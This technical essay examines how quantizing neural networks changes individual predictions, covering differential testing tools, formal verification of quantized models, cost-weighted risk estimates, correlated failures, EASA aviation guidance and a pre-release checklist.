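The fitness is

|p − p_Q| / 0.001 + novelty

where p and p_Q are the probabilities that the full-precision and quantized models give their first choice. Novelty is 1 if the search has not yet seen a similar pair of outputs, and 0 otherwise. If the two probabilities are 90% and 88%, the difference of 0.020 contributes 20 to the fitness. Novelty is worth as much as a difference of 0.001, so it matters only when a change leaves the difference almost the same.

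This small bonus made a large difference for some models. Without it, the success rate for an 8-bit LeNet-1 fell from 100% to 41%, presumably because the two versions' outputs were so similar that the search got stuck. The choice of operations mattered much less, and picking them at random made the search only 9% slower on average.

The fitness formula ignores the margin. If one version gives "cat" 99% and the other gives it 90%, the difference is large, but both versions are still far from changing their answer. An answer changes when the rounding error exceeds the margin. DiffChaser roughly measures the margin, and DFLARE roughly measures the error.

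DFLARE nevertheless worked very well. Tian and colleagues tested it on 21 pairs of models, 12 of them quantized and the rest compressed in other ways, with 500 seeds per pair and up to 180 seconds per seed. The table covers five of the quantized pairs, and a query is one run of both models.

| Network and data | DFLARE success | DFLARE queries | DiffChaser success | DiffChaser queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
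| LeNet-1, MNIST | 100% | 84 | 99.4% | 5,812 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (TensorFlow Lite) | 100% | 30 | 99.8% | 2,324 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 26 | 80.1% | 2,129 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 19 | 21.1% | 1,702 |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | 100% | 34 | 12.0% | 2,030 |

Across all 21 pairs, DFLARE took an average of 0.52 seconds and 25 queries per disagreement, compared with 52 seconds and 3,642 queries for DiffChaser.

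The success rate depends on the time limit. In a separate test with a limit of 5 seconds, it fell to 40% for the quantized VGG-16 and 11% for a quantized PlainNet-20. The PlainNet-20 result is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where searches on that network took 0.47 seconds on average. At that average, at most 9.4% of searches can have taken longer than 5 seconds, but in the separate test 89% had not succeeded by then. The two tests probably ran under different conditions, so the number of queries is a better measure of search effort than seconds.

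### What a found image shows

The LeNet-1 pair disagreed on only 9 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, yet DFLARE found a disagreement starting from every one of the others. The 9 images give an estimated disagreement rate of about 0.09% on ordinary digits. The search shows only that it can reach a disagreement from any of the images it started with.

Quantization moves the decision boundaries slightly, and the original and quantized models disagree on inputs between the old boundary and the new one. DFLARE sets no limit on the total change to an image, so it can keep changing the image until it falls in one of these narrow bands. This makes the 100% success rate less alarming than it sounds. DFLARE would probably do just as well at finding disagreements between two training runs of the same network.

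DFLARE stops at any disagreement between the two models, even one where the quantized model is right, so some of the images it finds are not transitory. To pick out the transitory ones, the tester needs the correct label for each altered image. The seed image's label still applies if the change is too small to affect what the picture shows. In one published example, the full-precision model correctly classifies an altered image of a cat, while the quantized model labels it "deer". But blur and noise build up over many steps, and a badly blurred 8 may no longer have a correct label.

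Tian and colleagues argue that their images are "highly likely" to resemble real ones because each operation imitates a real fault, such as dirt on the lens. This argument is weak for an image changed dozens of times, with each change selected for its effect on the two models. A tester can cap the total change, or ask people to label the resulting images without seeing the models' answers.

In *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues used a verification tool to find test images for which a full-precision network correctly classified every copy in a set of slightly altered copies. They then ran the 8-bit version on the same copies. With the subtlest changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, the 8-bit version classified every copy correctly for 2,737 of 2,775 images. It misclassified at least one copy of each of the other 38,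 even though the two versions had the same accuracy on the unaltered test set.

Across all the settings tested, between 0.3% and 1.4% of the images had a transitory copy. The rate would probably be higher for a random sample, because the verification step removed images that the full-precision network was close to getting wrong.

Ordinary adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a single network, are a poor source of transitory inputs. The full-precision model gets them wrong and the quantized model sometimes gets them right, which is the reverse of a transitory input. Duncan and colleagues found that, in the most extreme of their CIFAR-10 settings, the 8-bit network correctly classified about 48% of the images that had fooled the original.

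### Comparing and repairing quantized models

The difficulty of finding disagreements with the original model can help an engineer choose between compressed models with similar accuracy. Tian and colleagues made 13 versions of a VGG-16, each with weights deleted from a different layer. The versions' accuracies were all between 86.24% and 86.37%, compared with 86.34% for the original, but disagreements were much harder to find when the deleted weights came from the last layers. An engineer with plenty of unlabelled images could instead count disagreements, which also gives their frequency. Search effort is more useful when there are too few disagreements to tell the candidates apart by counting.

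Tian and colleagues also used the found images to repair quantized models. They trained a small additional network to predict the original model's answer from the quantized model's probabilities. On a test set with equal numbers of found images and seeds, the 8-bit ResNet-20 from TensorFlow Lite then agreed with the original on 15.04% of the found images. The repair also created new disagreements on 0.52% of the seeds.

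The repair looks worthwhile only because half the test images were disagreements. On the ordinary test set, the same pair disagreed on 62 of 10,000 images. If the two rates hold there, the repair would fix about 9 disagreements and create about 52.

### What a proof of agreement requires

Even for small images, it is impossible to prove that the full-precision and quantized networks agree by trying every input. A 28-by-28 grey image with 256 levels per pixel has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits. A verification tool instead describes both networks as a set of equations and conditions, and a solver searches for an input on which their answers differ. If the solver proves that a region contains no such input, the region contains no transitory inputs, whatever the correct labels are.

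Rounding makes it harder to find transitory inputs or prove that there are none. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its graph has two straight pieces, so a solver needs one yes-or-no variable to record which piece applies. After rounding to 8 bits, the graph is a staircase with 256 levels. According to *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025), an exact description of a ReLU rounded to b bits takes b + 2 yes-or-no variables. A network with 100 neurons therefore needs 1,000 variables at 8 bits instead of 100, and each additional variable can double the number of combinations to rule out.

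Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, translated the integer arithmetic of a quantized network, bit by bit, into an exact logical formula. For a digit classifier with 890 neurons, the solver took 3 hours and 41 minutes on the median problem and over 12 hours on the hardest. Each problem covered only small alterations of a single image. When the formula added up each neuron's inputs one after another, the solver ran out of time on every problem, so they split each sum repeatedly into halves.

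The tool can handle larger regions if it allows any rounding error of up to half a step instead of describing every step exactly. Any proof of agreement is still valid, because the allowed errors include every real one. But they also include combinations that could never occur, so the tool may fail to prove agreement in a region where the models do agree.

*QEBVerif* (2022) addresses the related problem of verifying a bound on the error that quantization causes in a network's outputs. Such a bound can help prove that the full-precision and quantized models agree, through the margin condition. If no score moves by more than e, quantization cannot change any answer with a margin above 2e.

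### Whether more bits always help

Giacobbe and colleagues asked whether a proof about the original network also holds for its quantized versions. For each of 244 images of digits, they checked whether any small alteration could make the network give a wrong answer. If none could, the network is robust on that image. They did this for the original network, treating its numbers as exact, and for quantized versions with 6 to 10 bits. The table gives percentages of the 244 images, and the last column is the total percentage on which the quantized version is not robust.

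| Bits | Robust before and after | Robust only before | Robust only after | Never robust | Not robust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.4 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 30.3 |
| 7 | 84.8 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 88.5 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 11.1 |
| 9 | 91.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 91.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

If an image is robust only before quantization, the original network gets every nearby image right and the quantized network gets at least one of them wrong, which makes that one a transitory input. The solver therefore proved that transitory inputs exist near 61 of the 244 images at 6 bits, 7 at 8 bits and 1 at 10 bits.

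Across the whole set, robustness rose with the number of bits up to 9 and then stayed level, but individual inputs don't follow this pattern. Giacobbe and colleagues show an altered digit that the original network and its 7-bit and 8-bit versions classify as a 3, but the 9-bit version classifies as a 7. The original network and the 8-bit version classify another digit as a 0, while the 7-bit and 9-bit versions classify it as a 5.

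The hand-worked classifier with weights 0.34 and −0.26 behaves the same way. A step of 0.1 changed its answer for the input (0.70, 0.90) from A to B. With a coarser step of 0.2, the weights become 0.4 and −0.2, and the score is 0.28 − 0.18 = +0.10, so the answer stays A. The coarser step causes larger rounding errors, but on this input they raise the score, which favours A. An engineer who has checked an input at 8 bits therefore has to check it again at 9 bits.

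### Bounding the confidence of disagreements

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen cover all possible inputs instead of the surroundings of one image. They don't try to prove that the models always agree, since they usually don't. They ask how confident the quantized model can be when it disagrees with the original. For each class c, their system, CoMPAQt, looks for

d(c) = the largest quantized margin on any input that the quantized model assigns to c and the original does not

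If the quantized model answers c with a margin above d(c), the original must give the same answer. This test is practical because it uses only scores the quantized model already produces.

The bound is easy to calculate for the hand-worked classifier with a step of 0.1 when both input numbers lie between 0 and 1. Quantization never changes an answer from B to A, so d(A) is 0, and an answer of A from the quantized model is always safe. It changes A to B when the second number is between 1 and about 1.31 times the first. The quantized margin is 0.3 times the difference between the two numbers. Within that band it is largest at about (0.765, 1), which makes d(B) 0.071.

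| Input | Original answer | Quantized answer | Quantized margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.90) | A | B | 0.06 | Below 0.071, needs checking |
| (0.20, 0.30) | B | B | 0.03 | Below 0.071, needs checking |
| (0.20, 0.80) | B | B | 0.18 | Above 0.071, safe |

The test catches the transitory input in the first row, assuming A is the correct label, but raises a false alarm in the second row. A single threshold per class can't avoid false alarms, because inputs with the same margin can lie on either side of the original model's boundary.

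For a real network, CoMPAQt puts both versions into one optimization problem and maximizes the margin. It replaces each staircase with a band that extends half a step on either side of the ReLU line. It also limits how far each neuron can differ from its counterpart in the other version, which rules out many impossible combinations. For one 8-bit network, these limits reduced the average bound from 3.38 to 1.36, and the bands reduced it to 1.14. The solver stops after 1.5 hours per class and returns the best upper bound it has proved. A looser bound causes more false alarms but no missed disagreements.

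The networks are very small, with either two hidden layers of 50 neurons each or two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The datasets are MNIST, a table of census records and a table of credit card customers. Calculating the bounds took an average of 0.4 to 1.5 hours per class on 32 processor cores. Scaling to a ResNet-50 would be very difficult, since the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

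The proof also assumes that the original network's numbers are exact and that the quantized version adds up its products without rounding. A chip with different arithmetic would need a different description.

### Correcting answers while the model runs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen used these bounds to build a system that always returns the original model's answer but rarely runs that model. It starts with the 8-bit version and accepts the answer if the margin is above the bound. Otherwise it tries a version with more bits, and it runs the original model only if no quantized version has a margin above its bound.

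Suppose the bounds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit version predicts this class with a margin of 2. The margin is below 10, so the answer could be wrong. A similar margin at 12 bits would also be too small, so the system skips to the 16-bit version, where a margin of 2 would be enough.

The table shows how often the margin falls short on four of the networks after plain post-training quantization. The last two columns give the average amount of computation for multiplication, as a percentage of the original network's, for systems that start at 8 and 12 bits. This amount is the square of the number of bits, with 24 bits for the original because a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits.

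| Network | 8-bit disagreements (%) | Short at 8 bits (%) | Short at 12 bits (%) | Cost from 8 bits (%) | Cost from 12 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, fully connected | 1.31 | 36.0 | 3.7 | 21 | 27 |
| Credit, fully connected | 0.18 | 19.3 | 1.0 | 16 | 25 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.34 | 86.1 | 9.0 | 37 | 31 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.97 | 85.0 | 5.1 | 34 | 27 |

At 8 bits, the fully connected MNIST network raises about 64 alarms for each real disagreement. So many images need a second run that starting at 12 bits takes less computation. Averaged over all 12 combinations of network and scale, the margin was too small on about 45% of test inputs at 8 bits, 5% at 12 bits and 1% at 16 bits. Quantization-aware training can reduce the number of alarms. On a convolutional network for the credit data, it cut the share at 8 bits from 24.7% to 4.5%, but it raised the share in one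 of the census comparisons.

The efficiency figures count only multiplications. If a device stores the 8-bit, 12-bit, 16-bit and original versions separately, it needs 68 bits per weight, more than twice as much as the original alone. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen recommend the system for devices that have enough memory but need to save power.

One proposal for smaller devices is an ensemble of low-precision networks. Several networks are trained from different random starts and quantized, and separate bounds are calculated for each. If the first network's margin is too small, the device tries the next. If none has a large enough margin, it returns the first network's answer with a warning. On the credit data at 8 bits, the share of test inputs with a guarantee rose from 94.83% with one network to 99.97% with four.

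When the second network's margin is above its bound, this guarantee ensures only that its quantized answer matches its own full-precision answer, which may differ from the first network's. Separately trained networks can disagree on many inputs, as Yan and colleagues found when they retrained ResNet152. The ensemble could therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one without warning.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried the first system, which adds bits when needed, on a simulated aircraft that had to avoid another plane. Five small networks chose when to turn, making one decision per second for 300 seconds. In 10,000 simulations, the corrected system followed exactly the same path as the original networks, with 16% of the computation for multiplication. Without correction, the paths differed by an average of 4,669 feet at 16 bits, 18,202 at 12 bits, 72,104 at 8 bits and about 1.3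 million at 4 bits.

To end up 1.3 million feet apart after 300 seconds, two paths would have to separate at about 4,300 feet per second, nearly four times the speed of sound, so these figures probably aren't the distances between the paths at the end. They may be distances added up over all 300 steps, in which case the average difference at 8 bits is about 240 feet. One changed decision can still have lasting effects, because it changes the aircraft's position and so the input to every later decision.

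### Agreement is not correctness

Quantization can change an aircraft's path without making it more dangerous. In the simulation that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate, the 8-bit networks left the original path but kept a safe distance from the other plane, while the 4-bit networks came within 500 feet of it. The proof guarantees that the corrected system flies the aircraft as the original networks would have, so it will also repeat any collision they would have caused.

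The same applies to any classifier. If a model gets 90% of its inputs right and its quantized version provably agrees with it everywhere, the quantized version is wrong on the same 10%. The proof rules out changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. For Rane's ResNet-50 under ONNX Runtime, perfect agreement would have prevented 114 new errors and 102 corrections.

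## What transitory inputs mean for the risk of deploying a quantized model

A team usually gathers most of its safety evidence on the full-precision model, the version it trains and studies, but its users get the quantized version. The quantized model gets transitory inputs wrong even though the full-precision model got them right, so evidence about a particular input may not carry over. Some of these errors may be very serious, and the team can't tell that by comparing accuracy before and after quantization.

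The mismatch is more serious for evidence about specific inputs than for average accuracy, which is easy to measure again. Suppose a team has collected 200 dangerous driving scenes, and the full-precision model handles all of them. Suppose also that each scene has a 1.5% chance of becoming an error after quantization, about the rate for ResNet-50 under ONNX Runtime, and that the errors are independent. The quantized model then fails on three scenes on average and has a 95% chance of failing on at least one.

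Rerunning 200 scenes takes minutes, so that gap is easy to close. But nobody will repeat a year of supervised road tests or a clinical trial for every conversion. The team can replay recorded inputs through the quantized model, but a replay can't show what would have happened after the first changed answer. In the previous section's aircraft simulation, one different turn altered every later input.

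### Weighing errors by their cost

Accuracy treats all errors as equal. To account for unequal costs, give each error a cost and compare the errors that quantization adds with those it removes:

added harm per input = (cost of right-to-wrong changes − cost of wrong-to-right changes) / N

Here N is the number of test examples. With more than two classes, a change from one wrong answer to another also contributes the harm of the new error minus that of the old one. If every error does the same harm, the formula reduces to that harm times the accuracy gap.

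For an invented example, take a screening test on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. A missed case costs 50 units and a false alarm costs 1. The full-precision model catches 90 of the 100 cases and raises 900 false alarms. Quantization then changes 100 answers:

| Change | People | Cost of each error | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before, missed now | 20 | 50 | +1,000 |
| Missed before, caught now | 5 | 50 | −250 |
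| New false alarm | 30 | 1 | +30 |
| False alarm removed | 45 | 1 | −45 |
| Total | 100 | | +735 |

Fifty answers become wrong and fifty become right, so accuracy stays at 90.9%, but total harm rises by about half, from 1,400 units to 2,135.

McNemar's statistic is zero here because quantization corrected as many answers as it made wrong. A weighted version multiplies each +1 or −1 by the harm of the error, then divides the square of the total by the sum of the squared harms. That gives 735² / 62,575, or about 8.6, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. The 95% interval for the added harm is still wide, from about 245 to 1,225 units, because the estimate depends almost entirely on 25 changed answers about people who have the disease.

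Something similar seems to have happened in the mammogram study by Kotla and Gomez. They report accuracy and F1 scores but not the numbers of missed cancers and false alarms. The two scores are enough to estimate the changes, because F1 is 2 × caught / (2 × caught + errors), where "caught" is the share of images that the model correctly calls malignant and "errors" is the share it gets wrong. Solving for the first:

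caught = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1))

The table gives the results per 100 images. The last column assumes that a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Network | Accuracy change | Malignant images caught | Change in missed cancers | Change in false alarms | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −6.5 | 27.3 to 28.5 | −1.2 | +7.7 | −5 |
| VGG-16-BN | −2.1 | 26.4 to 24.4 | +2.0 | +0.1 | +20 |
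| Wide ResNet-50 | −1.0 | 28.4 to 16.7 | +11.7 | −10.7 | +106 |
| ViT-B/16 | −6.4 | 22.4 to 5.4 | +17.0 | −10.6 | +160 |

Wide ResNet-50 lost the least accuracy, but it appears to have missed about 40% of the cancers it caught at full precision. ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy, almost entirely through extra false alarms, and its added harm is slightly negative. A clinic that chose the model with the smallest accuracy loss would have picked one of the two worst conversions.

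These estimates are rough because they come from averages over three training runs and assume that F1 treats "malignant" as the positive class. ViT-B/16's F1 score after quantization varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points, and ResNet-50's small gain in cancers detected could be chance.

Part of the damage may be easy to repair. Kotla and Gomez suggest recalibrating Wide ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 after quantization. If rounding has lowered most malignancy scores, the clinic can lower the score at which it orders further tests. But a new cut-off probably can't repair all the damage, because Wide ResNet-50's AUC also fell, from 0.784 to 0.721. The AUC here is the chance that a malignant image scores higher than a benign one, which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

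If all missed cancers do equal harm, total harm depends only on the net change in missed cancers, not on the number of transitory inputs. The individual changes still matter when errors of the same kind differ in harm, as missing a slow-growing tumour and missing a fast-growing one do. They also matter to individual patients, because someone whose cancer the original model would have caught gains nothing when the quantized model corrects another patient's result.

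### Copies that fail together

Engineers often protect a critical system by running three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1.5% chance of a quantization error, at least two fail together with probability

3 × 0.015² × 0.985 + 0.015³ ≈ 0.07%

Identical copies of a quantized model on identical hardware normally give the same answer to the same input. A vote among them is therefore wrong 1.5% of the time, about 22 times as often as if their errors were independent. Full-precision copies also share their errors, but quantization adds more errors that voting can't correct.

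In practice the copies may differ slightly, because each may have its own camera and the order of additions can vary between running programs. These differences help only when the input lies close to a decision boundary.

Converting each copy with different software has limited benefit if the converters change answers on the same images. In Rane's test, ExecuTorch changed 2.48% of ResNet-50's answers and LiteRT changed 2.42%. If the changes were unrelated, both converters would have changed the answer on about 0.06% of images. They both changed it on 1.9%, which is about 32 times as many and nearly four fifths of either converter's changes.

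A majority vote among two quantized copies and one full-precision copy works poorly, because the quantized copies outvote the full-precision copy on every transitory input they share. A better approach is to flag any input where a quantized copy disagrees with the full-precision copy and let a person or a slower system decide.

Shared failure also matters across a fleet. Ten thousand vehicles running the same model make the same number of errors on average whether or not they fail together. When they fail together, a single road sign can mislead every vehicle that passes it in similar light. The maker can then fix every vehicle after one report, although Hu and colleagues found with retraining that a fix can cause new changes on other inputs.

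### Whether the changes fall on particular groups

A low overall rate can hide a high rate in a small group:

group's rate = overall rate × (group's share of changes / group's share of inputs)

If 1% of all inputs are transitory, and 30% of those come from a group that makes up 2% of all inputs, then 15% of that group's inputs are transitory. The rate for everyone else is about 0.7%.

Transitory inputs may be somewhat concentrated in rare classes, because a network is trained on fewer examples of those classes and may classify them by smaller margins. A calibration set of 500 images also contains only about five from a class that makes up 1% of the data, although in *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization*, giving a class more calibration images didn't reliably help.

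The evidence is mixed. Hooker and colleagues found uneven effects across ImageNet classes, but some classes gained, and the effects weren't concentrated in rare ones.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one of its tests, quantization generally had only a marginal effect on disparity between groups of people. The test compares the probability that a language model gives to the answer "yes" for people of different races and genders, and records how often each group gets the highest probability. Disparity is the average distance from an equal share. With five racial groups, an equal share is 20%, so shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10% would give a disparity of 4 percentage points. The most noticeable effects came with 3-bit weights, and with 4-bit weights combined with 8-bit activations.

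This suggests there is no general shift against one group, but it doesn't show whether one group has more transitory inputs. The test measures which group the model favours, and changes in opposite directions within a group can cancel out. The paper also warns that small differences in probability can produce unequal outcomes when someone uses the probabilities to compare people, for example to rank applicants.

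Yahyati and colleagues measure something closer to transitory inputs. In their study of advice to rejected applicants, they count failures after quantization by subgroup and report the worst-off group and the gap between groups. Training the quantized model to preserve the advice lowered the subgroup failure rates with similar accuracy. These failures occur at constructed points, but the same breakdown would work for any count of transitory inputs.

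A team therefore has good reason to test whether transitory inputs are concentrated in particular groups, since there is too little evidence to assume that they are. A group with many uncertain answers will tend to have more changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so the team should report the two separately for each group.

### Models from outside suppliers

Frank and Ardis are particularly concerned about buyers who know little about how a supplier trained a model. They argue that a defence organisation is likely to buy models with a stated performance but no training on real battlefield data. Such a model may have biases, blind spots or deliberately planted weaknesses. The buyer may be able to send it inputs and read its outputs but not see its weights. Frank and Ardis expect operators of critical infrastructure to face the same problem.

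Whoever trains a model can make it accurate at full precision but unreliable after quantization. A supplier's stated accuracy is therefore not evidence that the quantized version is accurate, and good results under one quantization scheme may not hold under another. For example, the worst-case ResNet18 was nearly harmless when quantized with the policy trained for its robust counterpart.

But their experiment only partly fits this concern. In their scenario, the buyer distrusts the supplied model and uses its outputs to train a new one. The supplied model in the experiment was an ordinary ResNet50, and the brittleness came from later training of the new network. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a weakness in a supplier's model would survive this copying. It applies more directly to a buyer who runs a supplied network and bit-width policy unchanged, a case that Frank and Ardis leave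 for later papers.

Carelessness may be more common than sabotage. A supplier can calibrate on data unlike the buyer's or convert the model with poor default settings. In either case, the buyer should test the exact version that will run, on its own data and hardware. This test can still miss failures on inputs outside that data.

### Reasons to worry less

Good 8-bit conversions change very few answers. The Q8_0 build of Clef-flash turned 83 of 31,275 answers from right to wrong. Moving an unquantized model to another engine also changes some answers, and few teams would treat that as a safety event. When errors are similarly harmful, this is a strong argument that quantization adds little risk. The argument is weaker for systems that produce very many answers, since the same rate means about 2,700 such errors per million. It doesn't apply to conversions as poor as those of the mobile networks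 in Rane's test.

The original model was also unsure of many of the answers that changed. In that Clef-flash build, every changed answer was to a question where the original model's confidence was below 70%. If the system already sends such questions to a person, quantization may do almost no harm.

The mammogram study partly answers the objection. On the images where the two versions' outputs differed most, three of the four original networks were right 70% to 77% of the time, about the same as on all images, so quantization spoiled answers of ordinary reliability. The fourth network, Wide ResNet-50, fits the objection better, because it was much less accurate on those images than overall. The images with a more moderate difference (a similarity of 0.80 to 0.90) also fit it better, because all four original networks were less accurate on them than usual.

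Quantization also corrects some old mistakes, and a risk assessment has to count this benefit. These corrections offset new errors only to the extent that the harm they prevent matches the harm the new errors cause, and they can't offset a failure on an input that the system has to get right.

The most serious objection is that retraining changes answers too. For 5.2% of images, only one of Yan and colleagues' two ResNet152s was right. That is more than three times the share of images that were transitory inputs for ResNet-50 under ONNX Runtime. If a company accepts retrained models every month, it seems odd to worry about a smaller change from quantization.

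The comparison with retraining is fair, but it is a reason to check retrained models too. Retrained models are often validated again, whereas a team can easily treat quantization as a packaging step that doesn't need validation. Quantization is also easier to check, because the team can compare the quantized model with the original on any number of unlabelled inputs. Retraining often brings in new data or a new design, so the team expects many answers to change.

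### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators have written specifically about checking a model again after conversion. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, published the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning in March 2024. It is guidance for companies that seek approval, and it separates the trained model from the "inference model", the converted version that runs on the aircraft. The objectives that bear most directly on quantization are these:

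| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document any optimisation that may affect behaviour, including quantization, and assess its effect |
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for the conversion, including how far the two models' outputs may differ |
| IMP-04 | Identify every transformation after training and validate its effect |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has adversely altered the model's defined properties |
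| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the one used for verification |
| IMP-08 | Measure the converted model on the test set and explain any difference from the original |
| IMP-09 and IMP-10 | Test the converted model's stability and its robustness, including edge cases and unfamiliar inputs |

The test results also go back into the safety assessment, which should account for how serious different errors are. EASA allows an optimisation at the implementation stage only if it leaves the model's behaviour and performance unchanged, within tolerances set in advance. Any other optimisation has to go back to the learning stage, where the applicant verifies the model again.

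A tolerance on the accuracy gap alone wouldn't limit the number of right-to-wrong changes, and even a tight tolerance on each probability would let close decisions reverse. EASA mentions getting the same results on the same test set as one way to show that a conversion has preserved the model's properties. If that means identical answers, none of the 8-bit versions in Rane's test would pass. A practical compromise is to define a property that covers transitory inputs directly, such as requiring every correct answer on a list of critical cases to stay correct.

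EASA expects applicants to need special methods, such as formal proofs, for the check in IMP-06. It also notes in the same document that formal methods currently seem limited to local evaluations, which is consistent with the small networks and regions in the previous section.

An applicant who moves an approved model to a new inference platform can reuse most of the evidence from the learning stage but has to meet all the objectives from IMP-01 to IMP-11 again. A separate objective requires the applicant to analyze how much random starting weights and changes in the training data affect the result of retraining.

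EASA distinguishes purchased models that the buyer has to convert from those that arrive already converted and verified on a target platform. The buyer needs its own test set in both cases. The objectives from IMP-06 onwards also apply in both, so a buyer of a converted model still has to show that conversion didn't damage it. That could be difficult without the full-precision original, so the buyer could ask the supplier for it, or at least for its outputs on the buyer's test inputs.

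None of this is binding law yet. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published the first proposal in November 2025, took comments until March 2026 and had not yet responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

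EASA (2026) has released a draft third issue of the *Concept Paper*, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to systems that may run with no human user present. A check before release matters more for these systems because nobody is there to notice a wrong answer. In a paper on its general approach, EASA also says that AI systems may be sensitive to changes such as model updates.

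### A release check

The check compares the full-precision model with the converted version on the hardware that will run it. It doesn't have to take long. Kotla and Gomez converted a network and evaluated it on 704 mammograms in under five minutes without a graphics processor.

1. Fix the complete quantization scheme, including the calibration data and the engine. Before looking at any results, set the cost of each kind of error, the largest acceptable added harm and the list of critical cases.
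2. Run several fresh copies of both versions on identical inputs, to separate rounding from ordinary variation between runs.
3. Count right-to-wrong, wrong-to-right and wrong-to-wrong changes for each kind of error. Calculate the added harm with its 95% interval.
4. Repeat the counts for each class, for relevant groups of people and for each operating condition, such as night, rain or a particular type of scanner. Give the upper confidence limit for each slice.
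5. Examine every failure on the list of critical cases individually. Corrections elsewhere don't count against these.
6. Compare the two versions on unlabelled inputs from the place where the model will work. Have an expert label a sample of the disagreements, including some where the original was confident.

In aviation, the slices can come from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system has to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes this domain as a key part of the developer's safety case and as the framework for choosing the data. The limits of the domain and rare combinations of conditions are worth testing as separate slices.

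The results then determine when to use more precision:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A critical case fails in every quantized copy | Reject this scheme and try more bits, or keep the sensitive layers at full precision |
| The upper end of the harm interval exceeds the limit | Adjust the decision cut-off or the calibration, then use more bits if that isn't enough |
| One slice fails and the system can recognise it in advance | Use the full-precision model for that slice |
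| One slice fails and the system can't recognise it | Use more bits for all inputs |
| A high-cost slice has too few examples to judge | Keep it at full precision until there are enough |

After any of these changes to the model, the team has to run the whole check again. More bits usually help, but Giacobbe and colleagues showed that an input that is safe at 8 bits can fail at 9.

A device that stores both versions can also fall back to the full-precision model whenever the quantized model's margin is small. If a quantized run takes a quarter of the computation of a full-precision run, the average computation per input is 25% of a full-precision run plus the share of inputs that fall back. For Clef-flash, 16.3% of questions had less than 70% confidence, so rerunning those at full precision would bring the average to about 41%. That estimate uses the original model's confidence, but the device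 would have only the quantized model's confidence when deciding whether to fall back, so the team has to choose the cut-off from the quantized scores.

Frank and Ardis warn that if a dynamic system can choose its total number of bits, an attacker may send inputs that keep it at full precision and use up its power. They fixed the total partly for this reason. A device with a fallback needs a similar limit and a safe response for when it reaches it, such as stopping or handing the decision to a person.
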